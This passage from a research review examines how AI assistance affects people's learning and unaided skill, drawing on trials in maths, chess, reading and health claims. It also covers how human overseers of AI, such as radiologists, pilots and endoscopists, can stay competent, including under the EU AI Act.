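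People who wrote the draft themselves felt about as much ownership of the result as those who had no AI, while those who copied and pasted felt much less. The pattern was similar for how meaningful they found the work and how confident they felt about it. Yet those who copied and pasted were the most satisfied immediately afterwards, so people who choose the way of working that feels most pleasant may choose copying.

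Who writes the sentences may matter more than who goes first. In *From Planning To Revision*, an experiment with 253 people writing short essays, AI help with planning reduced writers' sense of ownership only slightly, even though planning comes before drafting. Help with drafting reduced it most.

People can feel that a text is their own without being able to write the next one unaided. A sense of ownership might encourage them to keep writing for themselves, which would give them practice, but researchers would have to track what they do over the following months to find out. Confidence is an even weaker sign of skill, because easy practice can inflate it.

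### Why a better decision may not mean better skill

Accuracy with an AI can fall without any loss of skill. In the meal experiment, when the AI's suggestion was wrong, people with AI-first versions did far worse than people without AI. They would not have forgotten within 15 minutes which foods contain carbohydrate, so they followed the suggestion even though they could have done better without it.

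Accuracy can also improve without any gain in skill. A warning that the AI is unreliable might make a radiologist reject more of its mistakes, but it would teach her nothing about X-rays. The students who rejected an invented theory because it contradicted their argument made the right decision, but they may be no better at recognising one next time.

Two designs that produce equally good decisions may have different effects on skill. The veterinary radiologists who answered first were no more accurate than the others, but they made every diagnosis unaided before seeing the AI's findings. If skill erodes through disuse, they should keep theirs longer. The rule that Berger and colleagues tested would give people the same practice, but those who never saw the AI's answer or the final decision would miss a chance to learn from their mistakes. To find out whether answering first protects skill,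 researchers have to test people later without the AI, as some have done for designs that use hints, delays or limits on help.

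## Hints, delays and limits on help: effects on later unassisted skill

A few researchers have given people different versions of an AI tool, then taken it away and compared how well they did alone. The versions differ in whether people must attempt the task before getting help, whether the help includes the answer, and who decides when help comes. Many of these trials changed more than one feature at once, so it is hard to tell which one mattered. Nearly all of the participants were learners, so a poor result is evidence that they failed to learn a skill, not that they lost one they already had.

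### Hints instead of answers

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known of these trials, which involved nearly 1,000 high-school maths students in Turkey. Some practised with GPT Base, a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, and others with GPT Tutor, a version that gave hints instead of answers. A control group had only traditional resources such as textbooks. Everyone then took an exam without AI.

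The table compares both AI groups with the controls. The percentages come from KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*, and the figures in standard deviations (SD) come from Contractor and Reyes.

| | Practice problems solved | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% more | 17% lower (−0.19 SD) |
| GPT Tutor | 127% more | About the same (−0.01 SD) |

The 17% is a share of the control group's average score, not 17 percentage points. The shortfall is modest, but these students had seemed well ahead while they practised.

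According to Knowledge at Wharton, GPT Tutor not only withheld answers but also drew on input from teachers. That input may have mattered because GPT Base made so many mistakes. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the vast majority of students with GPT Base just asked for the answer, and it was right only 51% of the time. Students who copied a faulty solution may have learned a faulty method, so some of the harm could have come from errors rather than missed practice. Current models seldom get school maths wrong, so a student who copies from one today would usually see a correct solution, but she would have even less reason to check it.

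Students with GPT Tutor solved more than twice as many practice problems as the controls, yet did no better on the exam. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, suggest that the students may have lost interest once they realised GPT Tutor wouldn't give them the answers. That seems inconsistent with their practice scores. Perhaps the hints helped so much that solving a problem with them didn't show that a student could solve one alone.

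Oreopoulos and colleagues tried to make hints more effective in a trial with over 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee. All the students practised maths on a platform with short videos, instant feedback and worked solutions. The researchers randomly gave some students an AI tutor designed not to reveal answers. Separately, they required some students to get three questions in a row right before moving on, so a student who relied on the AI for one question would still have to solve the next.

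The three-in-a-row rule led students to attempt 4.6 more questions in the first exercise and raised the share who got three in a row right by 29 percentage points. But students who had the rule without the AI did not clearly do better on a test about a week later. Among students with the rule, those who also had the AI scored about three percentage points higher on the material they had practised first, though the evidence for this gain is marginal. Practising the material at all had about the same benefit, so a single session teaches little.

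Students with the AI also spent about 1.6 minutes longer on each question in the first exercise, but they needed fewer attempts to reach a correct answer after a mistake. Students without the AI already had videos and worked solutions, which made it harder for the AI to show a benefit. Together with the Turkish results, the trial suggests that withholding answers can prevent harm, but that hints may add little to ordinary practice.

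### A button that revealed the best chess move

The longest trial lasted 12 weeks and involved 216 chess club members, who trained at home and could earn bonuses of up to $150. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani report it in *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025). According to Glessmer's blog post *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* (2026), the players had at least a year of training, and about half were 18 or younger.

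*AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the project's web page, describes the two versions of the program. In both, people played a chess engine adjusted to their level. At important moments, they saw an alert that the position contained a best move, but not the move itself. After they moved, the program either confirmed that they had found it or showed them what they had missed and explained why it mattered. One group could also press a button at any time to see the best move, the idea behind it and a suggested continuation.

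The players without the button improved by 64%, and those with it by 30%. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* reports that there was still a gap in follow-up tests some weeks after the training. Temporary annoyance at losing the button is therefore unlikely to explain the gap.

Both groups improved, so the button slowed learning but did not erode skill. The researchers did not randomly assign anyone to train without AI, but both groups learned more than students who had no access to the platform. This is weak evidence that even the version with the button was better than not using the platform, because people who sign up for three months of training may be more motivated than those who don't.

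Poulidis writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* that players pressed the button about five times per game in the first week and 11 times in the last. At first, players with the button had a clear advantage in training games, but by the end those without it had caught up.

Players with the button also completed 24% fewer training games. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, this would have cut the gain from 64% to about 49%, which accounts for less than half of the gap between the groups. The rest presumably came from learning less in each game. Poulidis and his coauthors traced the loss to requests for help in positions that were hard but within the player's ability. Requests in very easy or very hard positions had little effect. The theory of desirable difficulties predicts this pattern, but players chose when to press the button,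 so the comparison between kinds of request isn't randomised.

Strong players overused the button as much as weak ones. Those who had spent more hours a week on chess before the trial lost less from having it, but they still lost something. Many players noticed the risk and kept pressing the button anyway, whereas Macnamara argues that people may fail to notice a loss of skill. One player told the researchers that using the button wouldn't win games against humans later. When asked what kind of training they would choose in future, 40% of the button group picked a version with no tips, more than picked any other option.

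The button gave players both control over when they got help and access to the answer before they had tried to find it, so the trial can't separate the effects of the two. A button that only gave another hint might have done no harm, and revealing moves at times set by the program might have done just as much harm. Knowledge at Wharton suggests making people wait 30 seconds for a hint or limiting the number of requests, but this trial tested neither.

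Another way to keep learners working at the right level is to change the problems instead of the help. The Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight* describes an experiment by Bastani and Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung in which some students got a personalised sequence of problems and others a standard one, with everything else the same. The personalised group scored 0.15 SD higher in the exam.

### Reading before asking

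The Turkish and chess results suggest that people should work alone for a while before they get help. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) predicted the same before running their experiment in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, but found the opposite.

In one study, 334 university students in Berlin had 25 minutes to study a short excerpt from an economics textbook. One group could put questions to an AI tutor throughout. A second group could use the tutor only after reading without it for ten minutes. A third had only the text. Everyone then took a 25-question test without the text or the AI, earning €0.25 for each correct answer.

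Students who had the AI from the start scored 0.34 SD higher than those who only read. Students who had to wait for it scored 0.13 SD higher than the readers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 0.21 SD gap between the two AI groups would arise by chance about one time in 15. This is weak evidence that waiting does harm, and it doesn't suggest that waiting helps.

Most students read before asking the AI for help, even without a delay. Those with unrestricted access spent an average of 5.7 minutes on the text before their first question, and asked more as they went along. Those who had to wait sent a burst of questions as soon as the AI became available. Fischer and colleagues think these students had accumulated confusion that an earlier answer would have cleared up, which is plausible but untested.

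Students were poor judges of the best timing. On average, those with AI thought people should read for about 15.5 minutes before using it, and those without AI said 17 minutes. Both AI groups were about 0.2 SD more confident about their test scores than the control group, although only one had clearly learned more.

Several differences could explain why free access worked here and not in Turkey. The Turkish students could finish their work by copying a solution, while the Berlin students had nothing to hand in, so an explanation was useful only if they remembered it. The Berlin students also couldn't finish early, and they knew a paid test was coming. The procrastinators among them gained less from the AI than other students, and those who most wanted to avoid boredom gained almost nothing, though Fischer and colleagues call these comparisons suggestive.

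The students who waited also had ten fewer minutes with the AI, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of order. During those ten minutes they read a chapter and didn't have to answer anything. That is less demanding than attempting a problem, so the result may not apply to interfaces that require the user's own answer. The experiment also had no delayed test.

The best time for help also depends on how rushed people are. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to play a city councillor deciding whether to accept a company's offer to settle a water-pollution case. Participants had seven documents of varying reliability and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay defending their decision. Some had a chatbot for the first third of the session, some for the last third, some throughout and some not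 at all. The table shows average essay scores. Essays scored higher for each valid argument, reference to a document and comment on a source's reliability.

| Time allowed | Chatbot early | Chatbot throughout | Chatbot late | No chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |

People in a hurry did better if they had the chatbot at the start rather than at the end. People with 30 minutes did better on average if they started alone, but none of the differences between pairs of groups was reliable. The reversal itself is well supported, since chance would produce it less than one time in 1,000. Among people with 30 minutes, those who got the chatbot late also wrote less one-sided essays than those who never had it, apparently because some of them asked it for opposing arguments.

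Most of these essays were written with the chatbot's help, so the scores don't measure unassisted skill. The only tests without AI came straight after the essay and covered the same documents. Among people given 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot throughout remembered the main ideas of fewer documents than those who worked alone (a score of 2.03 out of 7, compared with 2.99). Nobody was then asked to analyse a new case, so the experiment can't show whether using the chatbot had weakened their critical thinking.

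### Answering before the AI does

Several experiments have tested whether people learn more with human-first design. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) asked people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient such as fat or fibre. Each nutrition fact, such as avocados being a significant source of fat, came up in three questions. The first checked what people already knew, the second came with help from a simulated AI, and the third measured what they had learned.

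In one experiment with 251 people, the AI gave its answer and a short explanation at the start of each question. In another with 268 people, participants answered first, then saw the AI's answer and explanation and could change their own answer. Both designs improved the decisions people made with the AI's help, but neither led to detectable learning compared with no help. The AI was always right, so bad advice can't explain the lack of learning.

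Surprisingly, answering first didn't help. In earlier research, people had learned a good deal by answering first and then seeing an explanation, as one comparison group did here. The main difference is that the program showed that group whether their answers were right, while the others got a suggestion from an AI that they had been warned could be wrong. Perhaps people read an explanation more carefully when they know they have made a mistake. If so, people will learn less from human-first interfaces at work, where the AI's answer is only a second opinion, than in a classroom.

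Other evidence is more favourable to having students answer first. In an experiment by Kumar and colleagues, summarised by Zhi and her coauthors, a language model's explanations of maths problems raised test scores most when students had tried the problems beforehand.

In the most direct test of order with a real delay, the effect was, if anything, the opposite. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a trial in which 552 US adults practised judging ten health claims. One group saw the AI's verdict first, a second saw evidence first, and a third practised with sources. After a median of eight days, 474 of them returned and judged 16 new claims from evidence cards, without the AI's answer.

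The evidence-first group did no better than the answer-first group. Its odds of a correct judgement were about 21% lower, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. If the answer-first group had been right 70% of the time, the evidence-first group would have been right about 65% of the time. The versions also differed in whether people committed to a judgement, could revise it and got feedback, so the order of evidence and answer may not be the cause. There was no group that skipped the practice, so it is unclear whether either version taught people anything.

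Performance during the first session would have been misleading. The evidence-first group got 92% of claims right with the AI and 64% on the next four claims without it, while the answer-first group fell from 89% to 69%. Part of each drop comes from losing the AI's help, and fatigue may also have contributed because the unassisted claims always came last.

### Explanations that leave something to work out

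In their third experiment, Gajos and Mamykina got a better result by removing the AI's answer. The 221 participants saw only the explanation and had to decide for themselves which meal it supported. They made better decisions than people without help, and this time they also learned. The finding held up when the researchers repeated the experiment with 300 people.

The extra effort was tiny, since someone who reads that avocados are high in fat and sees avocado in one of the two meals is only one step from an answer. Gajos and Mamykina think this step is enough to make people process the explanation. They point to a similar result from Dey and colleagues, who showed people their position on a map with or without arrows marking where to turn. Both groups found their way equally well, but those without arrows learned more about the area.

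The three meal designs can be compared only indirectly, because each was tested in a separate experiment with its own participants. People also took the final test in the same session. The approach also needs explanations that users can turn into an answer. A student can do this with a fact about avocados, but a doctor may not be able to do it with a list of the image features behind a program's diagnosis.

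The content of an explanation also matters. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) kept the AI's answer the same but changed the explanation. Most systems list the reasons for their choice, but a contrastive explanation compares that choice with the one a person would probably have made. For example, it might say why swimming would suit someone with sore knees better than running, instead of listing the benefits of swimming.

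Contrastive explanations compare the AI's answer with the choice a person would likely make. To generate them without asking for the user's answer, the researchers built a model that predicted what an average person would choose. They tested it on 628 people who had to recommend exercise. Those who saw contrastive explanations improved their own skill significantly more than those who saw ordinary explanations, and their decisions with the AI were just as accurate. People seemed to learn less when the AI compared its answer with a random alternative instead of a likely human choice, though the evidence for that is marginal.

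In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, one group answered first and then saw an explanation comparing the AI's choice with their own. Another group saw an explanation before answering, which compared the AI's choice with the one they were predicted to make. There was no detectable difference in how much the two groups learned, but the group that answered first felt less competent and less in control. Of these experiments, this comparison comes closest to changing only the order. However, people were tested in a single session, which can't show whether those who answer first keep their skills longer.

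### Who starts the conversation

The chess trial suggests that a program should decide when people get help, but a smaller experiment on writing doesn't support this as a general rule. In *The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 79 medical and nursing students and recent graduates write about charts from a simulated hospital ward. Half had a "reactive" agent, which responded only when asked. The other half had a "proactive" agent, which asked them up to six set questions, commented on their answers and told them when to move on. Both agents used GPT-4o and had the same information.

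In their conversations, students with the proactive agent more often connected what they saw in the charts to general ideas, while those with the reactive agent mostly asked for facts. All the students then wrote about a new set of charts on their own, and the type of agent made no significant difference to the quality of their writing.

With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a gap of about 0.63 SD or more, so it could have missed a smaller but useful benefit. It also had no group without an agent. Students who knew more about generative AI wrote slightly better afterwards. This knowledge seemed to matter more with the reactive agent, but that difference between the agents wasn't statistically significant.

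A more direct comparison comes from the Chinese physics trial that Contractor and Reyes included in their pooled analysis, in which some students chose the type of AI feedback and the system chose it for others. Neither version reliably raised exam scores.

Designers can also leave people in control and teach them to ask for help more effectively. *HelpCoach* (2026) tests a tool that guides learners towards targeted requests while they solve problems. One participant said that with ChatGPT, they would have pasted in all the code and copied the response. Immediately after practice, test scores rose by 1.9 points with the tool and 1.2 points with the baseline version, a difference that could be due to chance. On a later test, the group that used the tool kept its whole gain, while the baseline group was only 0.3 points above its starting score.

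The theory of desirable difficulties predicts this later divergence, which the delayed tests discussed earlier didn't show. But the reported statistics imply only about 15 people per group, so the effect size (1.1 SD) is probably an overestimate.

### Order, revealed answers or control?

The table sets out the main comparisons between versions of an interface.

| Task | What differed | Result without AI |
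|---|---|---|
| School maths | Answers or hints | Hints better by 0.18 SD |
| Chess | Button to reveal the best move, or no button | No button better (64% against 30%) |
| Economics textbook | AI from the start or after ten minutes | From the start better by 0.21 SD, weak evidence |
| Health claims | AI's verdict first or evidence first | No reliable difference |
| Exercise advice | Explanation before or after own answer | No significant difference |
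| Writing about charts | Agent waits or asks questions | No significant difference |

The strongest evidence is against revealing answers. The two clearest differences in the table are between people who could take a finished answer before trying and people who could not, and the meal experiments found learning only when the AI withheld its answer. Explaining the answer doesn't seem to be enough. The chess button gave the idea behind each move, but players could make the move without thinking about the idea.

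A finished answer isn't always harmful, though. People learned something from the cover letters that Lira and colleagues showed them, and they had to write the next letter themselves. Finished answers seem to do harm when people can use them without understanding them and the AI will supply the next one too.

Users' control over help matters mainly because of what the help can give them. The Berlin students had free access to an AI that could explain but had no work to do for them, and they used it sensibly. The chess players could get the move itself, and their use of help more than doubled. Limiting requests might therefore be a good idea when the help is the solution, but unnecessary when it is only a hint.

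Of the three approaches, requiring users to answer before they see the AI's answer has the weakest support as a way to help people learn. It stops people from copying before they have thought, but it doesn't make them study the AI's answer afterwards. The chess players without the button thought first and then studied the answer. They looked for the move, found out at once whether they were right, and could use what they had learned in another game. That combination produced the largest gain in any of these trials, but many workplace tools could copy it only where someone later establishes the right answer.

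Order may matter more for experts, who need to keep in practice, than it did for these learners, but none of these trials followed experts long enough to test this.

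## Keeping human overseers competent

An overseer is responsible for checking an AI's output and correcting or stopping it, such as a radiologist who reviews an AI's findings or a programmer who approves an agent's code. If people who work with AI get worse at a task, they may also get worse at noticing when the AI gets it wrong. But doing a task and checking another's attempt at it are different skills, and researchers have mostly tested how well people do the task.

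### Four skills of an overseer

| Skill | Example | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the task | Reading an X-ray without AI | Most of the experiments, and the colonoscopy records |
| Spotting errors | Noticing a fracture the AI missed | Debugging questions, repair tasks and mammograms with wrong suggestions |
| Knowing when to doubt the AI | Realising that it does badly on blurred images | Responses to wrong suggestions, mostly in single sessions |
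| Taking over | Finishing the day's X-rays after a crash | Simulated failures with pilots, and outages in customer support |

Checking an AI's answer takes some of the same skills as doing the task unaided. Someone who knows nothing about X-rays can't recognise a wrong diagnosis, so if a radiologist gets worse at reading X-rays unaided, her checking should eventually get worse too. But skill at the task isn't enough, since wrong suggestions misled even the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment. People may also keep some ability to check answers after they lose the ability to produce them, just as some Chinese speakers recognise characters they can no longer write.

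There is little evidence on whether long use of AI weakens the two middle skills. The programmers who learned the Trio library with AI trailed the controls most on debugging questions, but they hadn't known the library before. Experiments with wrong AI suggestions measure how often people accept them on one day, so they can't show whether the same people would have rejected more of them before they started using AI.

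### Four weeks of checking the news

Judging whether a news story is fake resembles oversight because the task is to find what is false. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for four weeks. At the start, after two weeks and after four weeks, each person judged four headlines with pictures, two real and two fake. They then discussed each one with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged it again. Finally, they judged four new items alone.

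The chatbot raised people's accuracy on the items they discussed with it by 21 percentage points on average. But their accuracy on new items, tested just after they used the chatbot, fell by 15.3 points between the first session and the last. Nearly all of the decline was in spotting fakes. A growing habit of answering "real" doesn't fully explain the decline, because that habit should also have raised accuracy on real items, and that accuracy hardly changed.

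People's accuracy, measured before they used the chatbot each day, fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, and chance would produce a change that large about one time in eight. Rani and colleagues suggest that people were tired or dependent on the AI straight after using it, and partly recovered between sessions. That is plausible, but by a rough calculation the difference between the declines measured before and after use could also be due to chance. Even a temporary dip could matter to overseers, who may check one case after another all day.

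The experiment can't show that the chatbot caused either decline. Nobody did the same task for four weeks without it, so boredom or harder items later on may have contributed. The researchers had also dropped the six items that the AI misclassified in testing. Participants therefore had little reason to doubt it and almost no chance to practise catching its mistakes.

Some participants seem to have misjudged what they had learned. Eighteen of the 67 were sceptical of the AI at first but grew more confident in it, and several came to believe it had taught them to detect fakes, even though the group's unaided accuracy had fallen. One participant admitted being "fairly passive" while the chatbot checked the stories.

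People whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to spot more fakes on their own afterwards (a correlation of 0.29). This fits the finding that hints do less harm than answers. But Rani and colleagues calculated many such correlations, so this one could be due to chance, and the chatbot may have asked more questions of people who were already doing well.

### A fuller test of checking skill

In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, a working paper revised in September 2026, Christoph Trattner proposes a protocol that would solve most of these problems. People first judge claims alone. The researcher then randomly assigns them to practise with the AI's verdict shown first, with the evidence shown first, or without AI, or to spend the same amount of time on something unrelated. Immediately afterwards, those who practised with AI judge new claims, with the AI available at randomly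 chosen times. One or two weeks later, everyone judges more new claims without AI.

The protocol produces two main measures:

Transfer effect = later unaided accuracy after AI practice − later unaided accuracy after another activity

Tool-removal cost = accuracy with the AI just after practice − accuracy without it

Suppose that on a later test, people who practised with AI get 70% of claims right, people who practised alone also get 70%, and people who did the unrelated activity get 60%. The transfer effect of practising with AI is then zero compared with practising alone and 10 points compared with the unrelated activity. If people score 20 points higher with the AI than without it just after practising, the 20-point drop when the AI is removed reflects the help it gives at that moment rather than a loss of skill.

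A test for overseers would also need an AI that is sometimes wrong. The assistant was always correct in the trial of health claims that Trattner uses as an illustration, so the trial measured how well people judge claims but not how well they catch an AI's errors. Trattner recommends varying whether the advice is right, in tasks where mistakes do no harm, and reporting separately how people respond to good and bad advice. Professionals who use AI every day would also need to be tested over months, because a one-week result can't show longer-term effects.

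### How a loss of skill can stay hidden

Suppose an AI gets 20 of every 1,000 cases wrong. An overseer who catches 70% of its errors misses 6. If her skill slips and she catches only 55%, she misses 9, or 50% more. But the combined accuracy of the overseer and the AI falls only from 99.4% to 99.1%, so a manager watching that figure probably wouldn't notice.

Even a manager looking for the change would struggle to find it. Reliably detecting a fall from 70% to 55% in the share of AI errors an overseer catches takes about 160 errors from before the change and 160 from after it. At 20 errors per 1,000 cases, that requires 8,000 cases from each period. Someone would also have to determine the right answer in every case, because the overseer's records don't include the errors she missed.

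The example assumes that she never overrules a correct answer. If she wrongly changed 1% of the AI's 980 correct answers, she would add about 10 errors, more than she misses in either case. An organisation therefore needs to count the correct answers she changes as well as the errors she catches.

### Manual flying

Aviation regulators have tried to preserve pilots' skills by encouraging them to fly by hand. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) asked airlines to promote this when appropriate, and its *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) gave more detailed advice. The agency wants airlines to assess manual flying in all their training courses and pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights when conditions permit, sometimes for whole departures and arrivals. Airline training must cover several manual exercises, including flying without reliable airspeed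 readings, which led 15 of 16 pilots in NASA's simulator to set off the stall warning.

The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, is more cautious about practice with passengers on board. Its non-binding bulletin *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) encourages manual flying in training and, "when feasible", on ordinary flights. EASA wants airlines to assess the conditions carefully first, and to use recorded flight data to check how manual flying affects precision.

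Neither regulator cites a trial in which extra manual flying preserved pilots' skills. The best support is indirect and comes from studies in which pilots with more recent practice flew more precisely. An FAA safety handout says that mental skills such as navigation "erode quickly" without practice and cites the NASA experiment, but that experiment tested each pilot only once, so it can't show how quickly their skills faded.

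Flying by hand may also train the wrong skill. A pilot can switch off the autopilot and still let the flight management computer track her position, so she gets little practice at the navigation that gave the NASA pilots the most trouble. She would have to work out her position herself to get that practice.

European airlines' automation policies differ enough to allow a better test. According to EASA, some require full automation except during take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude. Researchers could compare pilots from both kinds of airline in a simulator, though the airlines may differ in other ways, such as training.

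### Unaided work and tests in medicine

*Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, 2026) sets out the position of the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy. At least 90% of the voting experts supported each of its six recommendations. For example, doctors should be competent in standard procedures before they use AI, and they should learn about automation bias. Clinics should monitor quality measures such as the adenoma detection rate (ADR) before, during and after they introduce AI.

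Mori and colleagues based their recommendations on expert opinion because they lacked the prospective studies needed to grade the evidence. They say there is no established way to eliminate automation bias and related biases, and they know of no studies of training people to work with AI. They make no recommendation about when trainees should start using AI.

Clinics can detect a loss of unaided skill only if they count procedures done without AI separately. Mori and colleagues suggest that a "washout period", in which doctors stop using the AI, may be needed to see its effect on their own ability. Detecting a drop like Poland's takes about 800 unaided procedures, which might take a department months but a single doctor years.

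Another proposal is for clinicians to work regularly without AI. Ophthalmology Times describes recommendations, modelled on aviation, that hospitals measure how clinicians perform without AI and set a minimum amount of unaided practice. Marchi and Corbetta (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, surveyed 118 lung specialists in ten countries. Of these, 84% supported AI-free training and 70% favoured formal rules, such as a minimum number of procedures without AI. The survey measured opinions, and most of the ten countries had little AI in this field yet.

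Marchi and Corbetta compare minimums for unaided work to the hours of manual flying that they say the FAA requires of pilots. But in its 2017 guidance, the FAA advises airlines against quotas for manual flying, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. Medicine doesn't have that evidence either. Doctors in both Poland and Yokohama kept doing many procedures without AI, but unaided detection fell only in Poland. Nobody knows how much unaided work is enough, so any minimum would be a guess.

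### Planted errors

An organisation can also plant errors in some of the AI's answers and record whether overseers catch them, instead of waiting for real errors. In the example above, 160 planted errors would provide as much information as 8,000 ordinary cases, and the organisation would already know the right answers.

In *Embedding artificial intelligence literacy in endoscopy training*, Lei, Marlicz and colleagues (2026) make a related suggestion to use simulations in which the doctor and the AI disagree, so that trainees can recognize and correct both too much trust in the AI and too little. They would rather teach trainees to work with AI than withhold it, and they cite a study in which endoscopists who trained with computer-aided detection (CADe) later found more lesions than those who trained without it. Their letter reports no trial of the simulations.

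Experimenters often plant errors to measure how people respond to bad advice, as Tao and colleagues did with students' research proposals. This doesn't test whether months of planted errors keep an overseer alert. Frequent planted errors could also make her more suspicious than usual, so her score would overstate how many real errors she normally catches. In live clinical work, someone also has to make sure that a planted error she misses never reaches a patient.

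### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act has requirements for human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must enable overseers to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for malfunctions
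- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe stop

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers (the organisations that use the systems) must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need.

These requirements fairly directly address spotting errors and knowing when to doubt the AI. They address taking over less directly, because stopping a system safely is different from finishing its work. "Competence" could include being able to do the task unaided, but neither article requires anyone to test overseers without AI or check that they keep their skills. Trattner likewise presents the proposed measures as a recommendation, not a legal requirement.

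The AI Act's duty to make overseers aware of automation bias may achieve little. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias, and that the duty is hard to enforce. Awareness also may not change behaviour. Many of the chess players, for example, kept pressing the button even though they realised it could harm their learning.

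For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, Article 14 also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each person independently caught 70% of errors, together they would miss 9%. In practice they would probably miss more, because both are likely to make mistakes on the same images.

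None of these oversight requirements applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set new starting dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

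High-risk systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private clinic could therefore keep using older, unchanged software without meeting these requirements. The European Union also weakened an existing duty on providers and deployers, who must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI rather than ensure that it is sufficient.

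### When the AI is better than the overseer

One objection to these safeguards is that unaided skill matters less once AI outperforms people. Trattner points out that a calculator can be valuable without teaching arithmetic. Mori and colleagues say it is debatable whether AI that robustly outperforms people on complex tasks will still need a human to make the final decision.

The numbers partly support this objection. If the AI's errors fell from 20 to 13 per 1,000 cases, an overseer who caught only 55% of them would miss about 6, as many as the more skilled overseer missed with the older AI. But a better AI also makes it easier for an overseer to do more harm than good. With 20 errors per 1,000 cases, an overseer who catches 14 can spoil up to 13 correct answers and still improve the results. With only 2 errors per 1,000, she would catch one or two, so spoiling two correct answers would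 cancel out her corrections or make the results worse than the AI's alone.

The usual argument for keeping overseers competent is that someone still has to detect the AI's failures. An AI with high average accuracy can still be wrong on hundreds of cases in a row after a software update or a switch to a new scanner. An overseer doesn't have to be better than the AI to notice this, as long as she doesn't make the same mistakes. She can also ask for a second opinion instead of overruling the AI herself, so her false alarms do less harm.

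This reply is convincing, but it doesn't show that everyone who uses the AI must keep the skill. A hospital could have a few radiologists regularly read X-rays without AI, and it could compare the AI's findings with later laboratory results. But those radiologists would be hard to replace if new ones always trained with AI, and eventually nobody might have the skill. Bainbridge had the same concern about later generations of plant operators.

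Organisations have to choose which skills to preserve. Kevin Crowston told Scientific American that awareness of deskilling might prompt people to think about which skills they are "willing to outsource". Trattner suggests that independent ability matters most when people use a tool repeatedly, the task has strategies they can learn, they are likely to face similar cases without the tool, and mistakes have serious consequences. Reading X-rays in a hospital whose system sometimes fails would meet all four conditions, but long division usually wouldn't.

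### The cost of working without AI

When professionals work without a helpful AI to maintain their skills, their patients or clients may get worse results. Suppose that CADe raises the share of patients in whom doctors find an adenoma from 28% to 34%, roughly the improvement to expect based on an earlier trial of the Polish clinics' software. If a clinic turned CADe off for 100 of every 1,000 colonoscopies, doctors would miss adenomas in about six patients in whom they would otherwise have found one. To make up for this, the practice without AI would have to raise the detection rate in the other 900 by about 0.7 percentage points.

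Unaided practice could improve doctors' work with computer-aided detection (CADe), because they still have to examine the whole bowel carefully when it is on, but no study has measured this. The value of such practice as preparation for system failures depends on how often they happen.

In colonoscopy, working without AI may harm patients less than this example suggests. Mori and colleagues cite an analysis of non-randomised studies from ordinary practice in which CADe did not improve detection. The American College of Gastroenterology (2025) notes that a US guideline made no recommendation about CADe because evidence of its effect on cancer cases and deaths was so uncertain. Working without an AI that clearly saved lives would be much harder to justify.

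Clinicians can practise without exposing patients to that risk. Trattner advises against withholding help from people who would normally be entitled to it when they are making real, high-stakes decisions, and recommends simulations or past cases instead. A radiologist could read 50 old X-rays with known diagnoses every few months, which would test her skill as well as exercise it. A colonoscopy is harder to recreate because the doctor has to steer the camera as well as recognise what it shows.

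With human-first design, a doctor could practice during ordinary work by giving her own answer before seeing the AI's, and patients would still benefit from the AI. If the software saved those first answers, a hospital could also track her unassisted performance without scheduling separate tests. The record would be less reliable if she rushed her first answer because she knew the AI's was coming.
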